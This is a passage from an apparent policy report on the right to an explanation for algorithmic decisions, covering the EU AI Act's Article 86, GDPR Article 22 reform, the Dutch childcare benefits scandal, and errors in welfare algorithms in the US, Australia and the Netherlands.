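The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act isn't limited to solely automated decisions. The Commission's original proposal for the Act contained no such right. As AlgoSoc recounts, the Commission expected testing, risk management and human oversight to reduce the risk of wrong decisions, and relied on existing law to provide redress. So the first draft made operators responsible for understanding the system, and lawmakers added the affected person's right later.

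Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer takes "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision.

The bank might have to tell our applicant that the system recommended a refusal, that an officer considered overriding it, and that the officer decided against this because of several late payments. This could be more useful to her than an explanation of the score alone, because she would know at once that something was wrong.

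The right has three explicit limits. It doesn't cover systems for critical infrastructure, EU or national law can restrict it, and it applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. A person with a right to an explanation under the GDPR must therefore use the GDPR right instead.

Article 86 also applies only if the system is high-risk. AlgoSoc warns that organisations may avoid this category by arguing that their system performs only a narrow or preparatory task. That should be difficult with a credit score, because a system on the Act's high-risk list always counts as high-risk if it profiles people. But the entry for credit scoring excludes systems that detect financial fraud, so someone a bank rejects for suspected fraud may get no explanation. The Act also doesn't count a set of rules written entirely by people as an AI system. Our bank's scorecard probably is one if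 its points come from a model trained on past repayments, but the bank could dispute this.

Article 86 gives no right to a new decision, so the officer in the third version could explain the refusal perfectly and then decline to look at the file again. AlgoSoc still sees a practical advantage in being able to ask the decision-maker directly for an explanation, without starting legal proceedings.

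The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive goes further for many ordinary loans. If a lender's credit assessment involves automated processing, the borrower can ask for an explanation, give her own view and request a review, even if the processing was only part of the assessment. The directive requires member states to apply these rules from 20 November 2026. It would help our applicant if she were borrowing for a car, but she wants to buy a flat, and the directive excludes loans for buying property.

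### Whether Article 86 applies yet

The Act's timetable makes it hard to tell whether our applicant can already use Article 86. The European Union's amending regulation postponed several duties because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Parliament adopted it on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline. The main dates are now:

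| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions and most bans on particular uses of AI |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules on general-purpose AI models, governance and most penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | The rest of the Act, apart from the postponed parts |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |
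| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Article 86 seems to belong to the third row, because the regulation postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113* reproduces the amended text, which keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date. Two law firms also reject a general delay. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the postponement doesn't extend to obligations outside Chapter III, and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* warns companies not to assume a blanket extension. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), hosts a consumer manual that gives the same date for Article 86, although the manual predates the amendment.

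However, a bank could raise two objections. The first is that its system isn't legally high-risk yet, because the postponed sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes. The applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, which already includes credit scoring, and that lawmakers are unlikely to have left the right in force with nothing to apply to.

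The second objection is stronger. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to "operators" (including deployers such as our bank) of older high-risk systems only if their design changes significantly after the postponed duties begin. A stand-alone system counts as older if it was on the market or in use before 2 December 2027. Read literally, this exempts every such system in use today, so Article 86 would bind almost nobody until that date. After that date, a bank that kept its old scorecard unchanged could still refuse to explain it. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, in 2030.

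This grace period can arguably be read more narrowly. The regulation's preamble presents it mainly as a way to give providers more time, and discusses certification and changes to a product's design, neither of which a bank needs in order to explain a refusal. SRD Rechtsanwälte also describes the exemption as covering "high-risk obligations", which don't necessarily include Article 86.

The literal reading still looks more likely to succeed, since the drafters kept the Act's bans in force for older systems and could have done the same for Article 86 in the same sentence. The article has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but our applicant can't count on it. The Future of Privacy Forum also reports that several countries had yet to appoint the authorities responsible for supervising some AI systems, so she may struggle to find anyone to enforce it.

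Because of the delay, the AI Act won't require a bank's loan officer to be competent and trained until December 2027. Meanwhile, the bank can argue that the officer's involvement takes a decision outside Article 22 of the GDPR, and the applicant may lose her explanation as a result.

### The proposal to loosen Article 22

The Commission wants to change Article 22 itself. It proposed this in November 2025 as part of a wider package of amendments to EU digital law. *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes the package as an attempt to cut companies' compliance costs, with a projected saving of €5 billion by 2029. The package also included the postponement of the AI Act's duties, which lawmakers separated from the rest so that it could pass in time. They are still negotiating the changes to the GDPR.

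A bank can currently make a solely automated decision if this is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it, or if the applicant explicitly consents. Lawyers disagree about what "necessary" means. On a strict reading, if a loan officer could decide each application in ten minutes, the bank doesn't need to leave the decision to a machine and so can't use the contract exception. The Commission's proposal would let the bank use that exception even if a person could have made the decision. Applicants would keep their rights to human intervention and to contest the result.

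The proposal would also replace the "right not to be subject to" such decisions with a list of conditions under which companies may make them. This would probably matter less than the change to "necessary", because the CJEU already treats Article 22 as a prohibition that people don't have to invoke, and the new wording would still allow automated decisions only in the three listed cases.

The best argument for the change is that it might reduce pointless reviews. A bank that now employs an officer to click "refuse" because it isn't sure that full automation is legal could openly automate its decisions, and the applicant would have a clear right to an explanation and a review. Companies would also face less uncertainty, and customers could get quick decisions at night or on a Sunday.

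But the bank might drop useful officers along with the useless ones, and its applicants would then depend on complaints, which many wronged people never make. The change also wouldn't remove the incentive behind the second version of our refusal. A bank that doesn't want to give explanations could still keep an officer who approves the system's decisions without reviewing them, and claim that those decisions aren't automated.

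The member states agreed their position on the package on 21 October 2026. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) presents it as a simplification of the rules on data protection, privacy and cyber incident reporting. The changes White puts first in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* concern AI training, cookies and the definition of personal data (which the Council would leave as it is), but not automated decisions.

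Both sides of the debate criticised the Council. The privacy group noyb accused member states of creating "massive loopholes for AI" (*AI*, 2026), while the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv complained that they were retreating from simplification (*Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler*). The Council must now negotiate with the European Parliament, and the German IT security company usd expects an agreement in the first half of 2027 (*Digital Omnibus on AI*). Until then, the present Article 22 applies.

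### The British version

The UK has already loosened its own rule through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which replaced Article 22 in the UK's version of the GDPR. The new rules took effect in February 2026. A lender can now generally make solely automated decisions without showing that they are necessary for a contract, though stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. The lender must tell the applicant about the decision and let her respond, obtain human intervention, and contest the result.

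The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one without "meaningful human involvement", so the applicant keeps her rights if an officer approves the system's output without reviewing it. Ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, which could give applicants more certainty or weaken the test. But if an officer spends ten minutes on the file and misses the error, these safeguards no longer apply.

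## The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch government pays part of what working parents spend on childcare. The benefit dates from 2005, and by 2020 about 583,000 households received it. The tax authority's benefits office pays it in advance and works out the exact amount afterwards, so some parents always have to repay a little. But the office wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded far more, often tens of thousands of euros at once. Families fell into debt, and some lost their homes. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021.

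The office used an algorithm that discriminated, but the algorithm only picked claims for an official to check. Most of the damage came from what the office did to parents once it suspected them of fraud, and it suspected many whom the algorithm had never picked. The scandal is often retold as the story of a racist algorithm that accused parents of fraud, which is only partly right.

### One claim, from the form to the official's desk

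The most detailed account of the algorithm is *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 report by the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), the Dutch data protection authority. The AP's investigators demanded documents, interviewed staff and looked at the office's screens.

Suppose a Polish woman who lived and worked in Utrecht claimed the benefit in 2017. The office's computer calculated her entitlement from the information she entered and produced a draft decision. Once a month, the computer turned drafts into formal decisions and prepared the payments. Before that monthly step, the risk classification model, which the office had used since 2013, scored every claim.

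The model had learned from examples of correct and incorrect claims. The more a new claim resembled the incorrect ones, the higher its score. Much as our bank does, the model added up points on a scorecard for several dozen indicators, such as the distance between the home and the nursery. It then converted the total into a risk score between 0 and 1. One indicator was whether the claimant was Dutch, and on the May 2018 scorecard its two possible values were nine points apart. The office's director told the AP that being foreign couldn't produce a high score by itself, but it pushed up the score of everyone without Dutch nationality.

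This was a poor indicator even for finding incorrect claims. The Polish woman met the residence condition, as EU citizens do once they register with a Dutch municipality. People from outside the EU meet it with a valid residence permit. The model didn't use registration or permits as inputs, so it treated her the same as a foreigner with no right to the benefit. The AP noted that the office could have combined these facts into a more accurate indicator, and concluded that the office's use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory. In 2018 the office found that nationality no longer helped to predict errors, and by October it had dropped the indicator.

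Each month officials received the 100 claims with the highest scores. In another account, the office said it checked in principle every claim scoring above 0.8 and then added the next highest. If a parent's claim was selected, an official might check her details, phone her, ask for documents or invite her to the counter. The official could not see which indicators had raised her score.

Meanwhile she waited for her money. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes the immediate effect of selection as a suspension of payments, which fits a new claim like hers. If she had already been receiving the benefit and only reported a change, the office would have kept paying the old amount until the official finished. If everything was in order, the office paid her in full, including any arrears. A delay could still be serious for someone with a nursery bill to pay, but selection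 didn't by itself create a debt.

Parents knew even less than the officials. According to Amnesty, they weren't told that an algorithm had selected them, and they never learned their scores or the risk factors. The office asked them for more evidence, but often didn't answer when they asked what was wrong or missing. When some parents finally received their files in December 2019, officials had blacked out many of the pages. The AP also found no documentation of the model's training before March 2016, and an employee had deleted database searches on nationality, citing privacy rules.

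Amnesty adds that because an official was involved, the parent had no GDPR right to meaningful information about the model's logic. Parents whose claims the computer approved automatically had that right but little reason to use it.

### What a small fault cost

If the official found a missing signature on the childcare contract, or a late or incomplete payment of the parent's own contribution, the office could take back everything it had paid.

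Suppose childcare costs €12,000 a year and two parents each pay €200 too little. One has a low income, and the benefit covers 90% of her costs. The other has a high income, and the benefit covers a third of the costs. The table shows what each parent would owe under the all-or-nothing rule and what each would owe if the office had reduced the benefit in proportion to the costs they paid.

| | Low income | High income |
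|---|---|---|
| Benefit received | €10,800 | €4,000 |
| Debt if the benefit shrinks in proportion | €180 | €67 |
| Debt under the all-or-nothing rule | €10,800 | €4,000 |

The rule multiplied both debts by 60, and the poorer parent owed more because she had received more. A second rule made her debt harder to repay. Amnesty reports that if the office had labelled a parent a fraudster and she owed more than €3,000, it assumed deliberate intent or gross negligence without checking, and refused to let her pay in instalments. The office used this threshold to process thousands of payment plan requests faster.

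It also had a financial reason to be harsh, because it had to show that its new fraud detection methods recovered enough money from alleged fraudsters to cover their cost.

### Whole groups under suspicion

Many parents came under suspicion because of the childcare agency they used. A criminal gang had brought people from Bulgaria to the Netherlands, registered them at Dutch addresses and claimed benefits in their names. In 2013, as political pressure over this fraud grew, the tax authority formed a team, known by its Dutch initials CAF, to find organised fraud. The team often investigated childcare agencies, and all the parents who used an agency under investigation could become suspects.

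An investigation usually began with a tip, for example from the police or a municipal health service. Staff then retrieved data on all the parents concerned, including any second nationality, and listed the nationalities in a table. They thought a group with a shared background was more likely to be organised. The AP found no evidence that this information had ever helped an investigation.

In 2014 the benefits office twice searched for all claimants of one nationality. Before the first search, the tax authority had found false deductions for charitable gifts in the returns of 120 to 150 people and traced them to an address used by a Ghanaian organisation in Amsterdam. The benefits office responded by retrieving data on 6,047 Ghanaian claimants, at least 40 times as many people. Its own analysis found no clear link between nationality and abuse. The tax authority said it took this no further,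 but the AP couldn't confirm that, and Amnesty describes all 6,047 as having been investigated. The second search came after two identity numbers from an old fraud case became active again. The office retrieved data on 363 Bulgarian claimants, called 246 of them risky and decided to summon them to its counter.

The tax authority also kept a blacklist, the *Fraude Signalering Voorziening*, which recorded suspicions of tax and benefits fraud about some 270,000 people. People on it could face extra checks or be refused a payment plan, and they didn't know they were listed. The authority switched the list off in February 2020, and the AP fined the authority €3.7 million over it in 2022.

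### How much of the harm came from the algorithm

Amnesty, the source people cite most often against the algorithm, calls it a "small but important" part of the scandal, alongside harsh rules, rigid readings of the law and ruthless debt collection.

The AP criticised the model and the group investigations separately. The tax authority told the AP that CAF didn't use the model to choose its cases, though investigators sometimes looked up the scores of parents they already suspected. According to the AP, the model counted anyone with a Dutch passport as Dutch, so a parent with both Dutch and Turkish nationality got no extra points for being Turkish, a point that is often misunderstood. Investigators retrieved second nationalities themselves. The cabinet later admitted that parents with dual nationality were more likely to be investigated, but the model's nationality indicator can't be the reason.

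Parliament's later inquiry gives even more weight to law and policy. The Tweede Kamer's *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law", 2024) lists bad choices in making and applying legislation as its first conclusion. Its second is that officials treated people who made small mistakes as fraudsters. The cabinet's reply notes that the committee examined fraud policy back to 1992, long before the model existed.

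A rough calculation supports this. At 100 claims a month from the start of 2013 until the office shut the model down in July 2020, officials would have received about 9,000 claims. By mid-2021, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims. Even if every claim had belonged to a different innocent family, the model would have selected only about a fifth as many families as there were victims. The true number could be higher, since the office also described a cut-off of 0.8, but it would have to be several times higher to account for most of the victims.

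The sources also disagree about what kind of discrimination this was. The AP found discrimination by nationality but not enough evidence of racial discrimination. Amnesty calls the model racial profiling. It considers the AP's distinction between nationality and race a misreading of human rights law, because nationality is part of what defines an ethnic group. The disagreement affects what victims can claim, but both think the office should never have used the indicator in this way.

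### How the truth came out

The first people to work out what was happening each dealt with many families. Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran a childminding agency in Eindhoven, took up the cases of parents who had lost their benefits in a CAF investigation of the agency. Nextens, a Dutch tax news service, reports that in 2016 an Eindhoven agency discovered that the tax authority was keeping parents' second nationalities in a spreadsheet. A nursery in Almere also complained after half of its parents lost their benefits. Almost all of the parents who lost them were of foreign origin.

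In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the benefits office, wrote an internal memo about the Eindhoven case. She concluded that the office had acted reprehensibly and should compensate the parents. Her superiors did not follow her advice, and the public learned of the memo only in October 2020.

Outside bodies had trouble as well. In April 2017 the AP received a tip about the records of dual nationality. The tax authority replied in July that it held no such data on Dutch claimants and didn't use nationality to select people for checks. In August the National Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against the government, found that the office had treated 232 families disproportionately harshly and recommended compensation. The recommendation wasn't binding, and the government ignored it.

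Journalists and members of parliament brought the affair to public attention. From 2018, Jan Kleinnijenhuis of the newspaper Trouw and Pieter Klein of the broadcaster RTL published a series of revelations, while the MPs Pieter Omtzigt and Renske Leijten kept demanding documents from ministers. In April 2019, the office's director admitted to the AP that the 2017 reply had been wrong or incomplete. That same day, AP investigators saw that the office's system listed a claimant as both Dutch and Turkish.

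A parliamentary committee questioned ministers and officials, including Palmen, in late 2020. It called the parents' treatment an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned a month later. The AP later fined the finance minister €2.75 million for the office's use of nationality, according to the Dutch IT magazine Computable. In a January 2025 debate, MPs asked for one last attempt to find out how the model had come about, according to a letter from DG Toeslagen (2025), the government's benefits directorate.

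### The victims and their compensation

After the committee's report, the government promised at least €30,000 to every parent it had wrongly accused of fraud. By June 2021, 19,000 of the 42,000 parents who had come forward had received this money, and the government had announced payments for about 70,000 children. Amnesty objected that a fixed sum did not account for individual circumstances or compensate for discrimination.

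By the deadline at the end of 2023, about 69,000 people had applied for compensation. By 2025 the government had recognised just over 40,000 parents as victims. Those who lost more than €30,000 can claim further damages, but proving what a bankruptcy or divorce cost can take years, especially when the tax office has lost or destroyed some of the records.

In 2026, the finance ministry still had a state secretary for compensating victims, a post Palmen had taken in December 2024. In March 2026, MPs had to remind the government of its promise to report every year on the inquiry's recommendations, according to the Ministerie van Financiën's *Reactie verzoek VC SZW over voortgangsrapportage aanbevelingen PEFD* (2026).

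### Would an official who saw the reasons have acted?

Suppose the official handling the Polish woman's claim had seen that it scored high because she wasn't Dutch and her nursery was far from her home. The official could have disregarded her nationality and phoned to ask about the distance. She might have explained that the nursery was next to her work, and the official could have ended the check there.

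The best argument for informing the operator in this case is that officials can check a specific reason and dismiss it, whereas officials who know only that a claim is "high risk" may keep looking until they find something. Officials who saw the reasons every month might also have noticed that many of the foreign claimants on their list had done nothing wrong.

But the reasons explained only why the model had picked her. The official couldn't learn from them whether she had signed the contract and paid her share. If she had paid €200 too little, an official with a perfect explanation of the model's choice would still have applied the all-or-nothing rule and demanded €10,800.

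Some people inside the office did understand the problem, but their understanding had limited effect. Early in 2018 an employee questioned whether it was useful to list nationalities in fraud investigations, and in April said the table would no longer include them. Management stopped requesting the data in June 2019, 14 months later. The employee could change a table and eventually influence a practice, but Palmen's memo asked for much more. To act on it, the office would have had to admit that it was wrong and pay hundreds of families. Palmen understood the Eindhoven case better than she could have from any risk score, but she couldn't get the families their money.

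Some officials might also have used the information badly. Amnesty reports that civil servants called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". Telling such officials that nationality had raised a score could have confirmed their prejudice. Some participants in the Dutch experiments similarly accepted predictions that fitted a stereotype.

### Would a parent who saw them have won?

A clear explanation could have been enough for some parents. Tweede Kamer's *Rapport van de parlementaire enquêtecommissie Fraudebeleid en Dienstverlening* (2024) records a debate in which an MP said that the tax authority had lost documents parents sent in, while demanding excessive proof from them. A parent who was told that her contract was missing could have sent it again without knowing anything about the model.

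An explanation could also have helped parents in a group investigation. If the office had told a mother that it suspected her childminding agency, she could have replied that nobody had accused her of anything and asked what evidence it had against her. She would still have had to prove she was entitled to the benefit.

For years the Council of State, the highest court for benefit disputes, accepted that a parent who couldn't prove she had paid all her costs had no right to any of the benefit. In October 2019 it ruled instead that the office could award the benefit in proportion to what she had paid, although Parliament hadn't changed the law. With the same facts and the same explanation, the mother who was €200 short would have owed €10,800 before the ruling and about €180 after it.

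Learning about the nationality indicator wouldn't have saved her either. She could have complained of discrimination, and the AP's findings suggest she would have been right, but even if the office had then removed the indicator, she would still have been €200 short. Amnesty's stronger argument is that openness would have exposed the discrimination sooner. The Eindhoven spreadsheet supports this, since a single discovery about nationality gave the AP a reason to investigate. An explanation can therefore help a lawyer or regulator even when it doesn't win the parent's case.

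Relying on outside bodies from the start would not have been enough either. The Council of State upheld the rule that did much of the damage. The Ombudsman saw the injustice in 2017 but couldn't order anyone to stop it, and the Dutch Data Protection Authority (AP) at first received false information. Parents got help when several of these institutions, the press and parliament put pressure on the tax office at the same time, which took years.

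### Data, logic and policy errors

The main failures included all three kinds of error:

| Failure | Kind of error | Why nobody corrected it sooner |
|---|---|---|
| The office lost documents and treated them as missing | Data | It often didn't tell parents what was missing |
| The blacklist recorded unproven suspicions | Data | People didn't know they were on it |
| The model used nationality instead of the right to live in the country | Logic, and policy because it was unlawful | Neither the official nor the parent saw the indicators |
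| Suspicion of an agency counted against all its parents | Logic | Investigators saw the shared agency as a sign of organised fraud |
| A small fault forfeited the whole benefit | Policy | The highest court upheld the rule until October 2019 |
| The office assumed intent or gross negligence above €3,000 | Policy | It did so automatically, to save time |

Better explanations would have helped most with the first four. The last two left families with debts they couldn't pay over small mistakes, and sometimes over mistakes they hadn't made. Many officials and parents understood the all-or-nothing rule, but they needed someone with the power to overturn it.

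### The call to stop profiling

In May 2026 the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme (state commission against discrimination and racism) called on the Dutch government to stop using data to profile people. The government had set up the commission in 2022, partly because of the childcare scandal. The commission's *Principes voor profilering* (2026) covers current and planned profiling in general, not only fraud detection.

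The commission argues that people often don't know that an agency has profiled them, so they can't challenge the profiling effectively. Models trained on past checks can also repeat the bias of those checks, and several agencies may keep picking the same people. It adds that agencies often can't show that profiling works better than checking people at random, and that they have too much freedom to judge their own systems. A 2025 study by Algorithm Audit found that the government had classed only 13 of 370 algorithms as high-risk.

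The commission recommends that agencies check either everyone or a random sample. If the government insists on profiling, it should first prove that profiling is necessary and doesn't discriminate. A central supervisor should test each system before it is used and consider the combined effect of profiling by different agencies.

Random checks can find far fewer wrong claims than checks chosen by a model. Suppose 5% of claims are wrong and an agency can check 100 a month. A random sample would find about five wrong claims. A model that was right about 40% of the claims it picked would find 40, and the agency would need 800 random checks to match it. The commission replies that the aim is to get people to follow the rules, not to catch as many wrong claims as possible. Groups that know the agency rarely checks them may become less careful. Random checks would also show how common errors are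 in each group, which an agency can't learn by checking only the people it already suspects.

Random selection would have ended the model's discrimination against foreign parents. It wouldn't have protected anyone from the all-or-nothing rule, because a mother picked at random who was €200 short would have owed the same €10,800. It also wouldn't have stopped investigators from pursuing every parent at an agency after a tip, unless the office had changed how it handled tips.

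The commission repeated its call in its final report in June. The same month, the MP Beckerman proposed in *Motie van het lid Beckerman* (2026) that parliament ask the government to carry out the recommendations. The government said it would respond to the recommendations and the final report together.

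## How errors in other welfare systems came to light

In the Dutch childcare scandal, officials who understood the problem made no progress until lawyers, journalists and members of parliament forced the government to act. This section looks at seven other welfare systems, in the US, Australia and the Netherlands, to help test whether that is typical. It mainly compares who found each error and what they had to understand to find it.

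### Cuts to home care in Arkansas and Idaho

Bradley Ledgerwood lives in rural Arkansas and has cerebral palsy, so he needs help with eating, dressing and moving. The state used to pay for 56 hours of care a week from his parents, based on a nurse's assessment. After it adopted an algorithm, it paid for only 32, although his condition hadn't changed. His family began to wonder whether he would have to move into a nursing home (Brown, Richardson and colleagues, 2020, *Challenging the Use of Algorithm-driven Decision-making in Benefits Determinations*).

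Under the new system, an assessor asked each person about their abilities and health. The algorithm used the answers to put the person in a group, which determined their hours of care. The assessor could see the answers and the result but couldn't explain or reverse a cut. About 4,000 of the 8,000 people on the programme faced cuts, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by one of their lawyers.

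Ledgerwood could tell that 32 hours weren't enough, but not why he got them. Legal Aid of Arkansas sued the state. The Markup (2020) reports that during the case, advocates discovered that the company installing the software had failed to account properly for some conditions, including diabetes. A claimant couldn't have found this logic error by checking his own answers. The state was also poorly placed to find it. Kevin De Liban, a lawyer who brought the case, says in Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) that nobody on Arkansas's staff could explain the algorithm.

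Arkansas argued that nurses' decisions had been open to favouritism, and said that many people had gained hours. Brant Fries, a professor who designs such assessment systems, thought the state had introduced the change badly but didn't think people needed to understand the algorithm. In University of Michigan IHPI's *What happens when an algorithm cuts your health care*, he says that his washing machine isn't simple either, and that at some point people have to trust the experts. But trusting a system's designers doesn't protect people when another company installs it wrongly.

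The lawyers stopped the algorithm in the state courts because Arkansas hadn't mentioned the new method in the public notice of its proposed rule, not because they proved the formula was faulty. In a separate case, a federal judge required the state to tell people the specific factors behind a cut. Four days after a court permanently blocked the rule, Arkansas issued an emergency version, which a court also blocked. According to the lawyer, a later system classed 30% of people on the programme as ineligible for any care, and many lost it before they could appeal.

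Idaho built its own formula to set budgets for people with developmental disabilities. An assessor filled in a form, and a budget tool started from a fixed sum and added or subtracted money for each answer. One woman's calculation began at $24,476.75. The tool subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, giving $30,167.94 before other adjustments. Around 2011 some people's budgets fell by as much as 42%, and the state refused to disclose the formula because it was a trade secret.

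Lawyers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued and obtained the records behind the tool. The U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) gives their main findings. The state had started with 3,512 people's records but used only 733 to build the tool, because so many were wrong or incomplete. One record showed a budget of $24 million. Officials estimated that the tool gave 10% to 15% of people too little, but they had never checked the actual number.

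People could appeal, but managers would raise a budget only if "health and safety" required it, and nobody had defined the phrase. A manager who refused didn't have to say why. Hearing officers couldn't change a budget themselves, and an ACLU lawyer recalls them saying they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the tool's result.

In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2015), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld an order that stopped the cuts. The court relied on due process, the constitutional right to fair treatment before the state takes something away. A notice must give reasons in enough detail for the person to "prepare a responsive defense".

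The trial judge applied this strictly. Idaho's third version of the notice let an assessor tick a box saying she had "verified" an improvement, without explaining how. A person can't dispute a finding that he has become better at dressing himself unless he knows who reported it. The judge rejected the notice and ordered Idaho to plan written standards, regular tests of the tool and a competent helper for everyone who appealed. He wrote that notice and an explanation "will mean little" to a disabled person who has to appeal alone. At the time, 859 participants had no legal guardian and didn't live with a close relative.

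The order that stopped the cuts restored about $30 million of assistance a year, according to ACLU of Idaho's *Ruling Mandates Important Protections for Due Process Rights of Idahoans*. Replacing the tool has been much harder. The court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed this up, but ACLU of Idaho says on its *K.W. v. Armstrong* page, last updated in November 2025, that the state still hasn't introduced a fair system.

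### False debts in Michigan and Australia

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to compare claimants' reports with their employers' reports. If the two differed, the system could issue a fraud finding against the claimant without anyone looking at the case.

Northern Express describes a claimant called Martin who had a part-time job. Her employer paid her every two weeks, so she reported half of each payment as her weekly income. The employer reported what she had earned each week. If she earned $150 one week and $250 the next, for example, she would have reported $200 for both, so the weekly figures differed even though the totals matched. It took Martin a year and a half to clear her name, and she learned the details of the accusation only at the end.

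A fraud finding carried a penalty of four times the alleged overpayment, plus interest. The agency took money from people's wages and tax refunds to collect it.

Steve Gray, a law professor, suspected that something was wrong without seeing the code, because fraud cases had surged around the time the new system arrived. Michigan Public (2015) reported that the agency established over 26,000 cases in 2014, more than five times the yearly average. The Detroit Free Press later obtained records that pointed to a fault in importing data, which meant the system often accused people without all the information it needed.

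The state's own reviews showed the scale of the problem. The groups in the table overlap.

| Cases reviewed | Number | Fraud finding reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by the computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| Identified by the computer, with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| People who hadn't appealed | over 62,000 | about 70% |

The first row comes from Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017), the second from the State of Michigan's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), and the third from WKAR (2017).

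Nearly half of the cases with staff involvement were wrong, about half the rate for cases without it, though the two groups may have been different kinds of cases to begin with. In 72% of the staff-involved cases that were reversed, the agency had originally averaged people's quarterly wages. A staff member who relied on the average would have had little reason to doubt it.

The last row is even more worrying for anyone who relies on appeals. The state later reversed fraud findings against about 44,000 people who had never appealed. Michigan refunded $20.8 million in 2017. Carr (2024) reports in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* that about 3,000 people then shared a $20 million settlement, which a court approved in January 2024.

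Vredenburgh's fruit picker, described earlier, would have received her false debt notice from Australia's Robodebt scheme, which averaged income over a whole year. Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in six months of work, then claimed benefits for six months while earning nothing. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, that is A$1,000 a fortnight, so the system would treat them as having hidden A$1,000 in each of their 13 fortnights on benefits. Before the scheme, staff typically asked employers for the real figures. Under Robodebt, people had to disprove the debt themselves, often with payslips that were years old.

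Averaging was a logic error that created data errors, namely the false fortnightly figures. It was also a policy error, because the law didn't allow the government to establish a debt from averages alone.

Some people recognised this early. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears benefit appeals, ruled in five cases that averaging couldn't prove a debt. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, and the government didn't appeal, so the rulings helped only those five people. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, wrote to the head of her department that year to explain how the scheme was producing wrong debts, but it continued for more than two years.

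The scheme ended after Deanna Amato challenged her debt in the Federal Court with the help of Victoria Legal Aid. When officials recalculated the debt from her actual earnings, it fell from more than A$2,000 to A$1.48. In November 2019 the government conceded that the original debt was unlawful. In 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million to hundreds of thousands of people, and in September 2025 it agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. Amato's lawyers had to understand the averaging rule and the law on debts, both much simpler than a machine-learning model.

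### Suspicion scores in the Netherlands

Like the childcare benefits model, three other Dutch systems only picked people for investigation. SyRI combined government data on things like work, benefits and taxes to flag people who might be committing fraud. According to OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?*, public bodies used it only in neighbourhoods with many low-income households. People could be on its list without knowing.

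Campaign groups sued, and in February 2020 a court in The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI because it violated the right to private life. The court concluded that the system wasn't transparent and verifiable enough to justify such an intrusion, and it saw a risk of bias against poor people and immigrants. It didn't find that SyRI had wrongly flagged a particular person, and it couldn't have checked, because the state hadn't disclosed the risk model even to the judges.

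Rotterdam was far more open. From 2017 to 2021 the city scored its welfare recipients with a model that combined 500 decision trees and used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, gender, language and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. Each year the city investigated about 1,000 people with the highest scores. This could mean a document check or a home visit, where investigators reportedly counted toothbrushes.

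Lighthouse Reports, an investigative journalism organisation, spent nearly two years obtaining the model and its code. The city refused to hand over the training data but accidentally left it, with names removed, in the code of a web page that displayed charts. The journalists could then copy the data, change one fact about everybody and compare the scores. The same people were about 2.2 times as likely to be flagged with poor Dutch as with good Dutch. A migrant mother was more than five times as likely to be flagged as a single Dutch man.

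The model was also inaccurate. Random checks found a breach of the rules, deliberate or not, in about 21 cases out of 100. The city's own evaluation found the model 50% better than random selection, which suggests that about 32 out of every 100 people it picked had broken a rule and more than two-thirds had done nothing wrong. Age influenced the scores most, and being young raised them, yet the training data included only 52 people under 27, compared with about 880 in a representative sample.

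Lighthouse Reports couldn't tell whether the model was wrong more often about migrants or women, because Rotterdam withheld the results of past investigations. The city had found the bias before the journalists did. It says it changed the model's variables four times and suspended the model in 2021 after its own tests found bias it couldn't remove. The code contained a script to check for unequal treatment, but the city confirmed that nobody had used it.

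The student-grant agency, DUO, used a much simpler system from 2012 to 2023 to find students who claimed the higher grant for living away from home while living with their parents. The risk score depended on the student's age, the distance to the parents' address and the type of education. A score of 100 would become 120 for a student on the lowest vocational courses but 80 for one at university. Caseworkers then used the score and further criteria to choose whom to visit.

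Knowing where she lived didn't tell a student why DUO had selected her. Amnesty International's *Profiled Without Protection* recounts how journalists asked 32 lawyers about the students they had represented and found that 367 of the 376 had a migration background. Lawyers' clients aren't a random sample, but external researchers later confirmed that the selection disadvantaged students with a migration background. The caseworkers' extra criteria probably increased this disadvantage.

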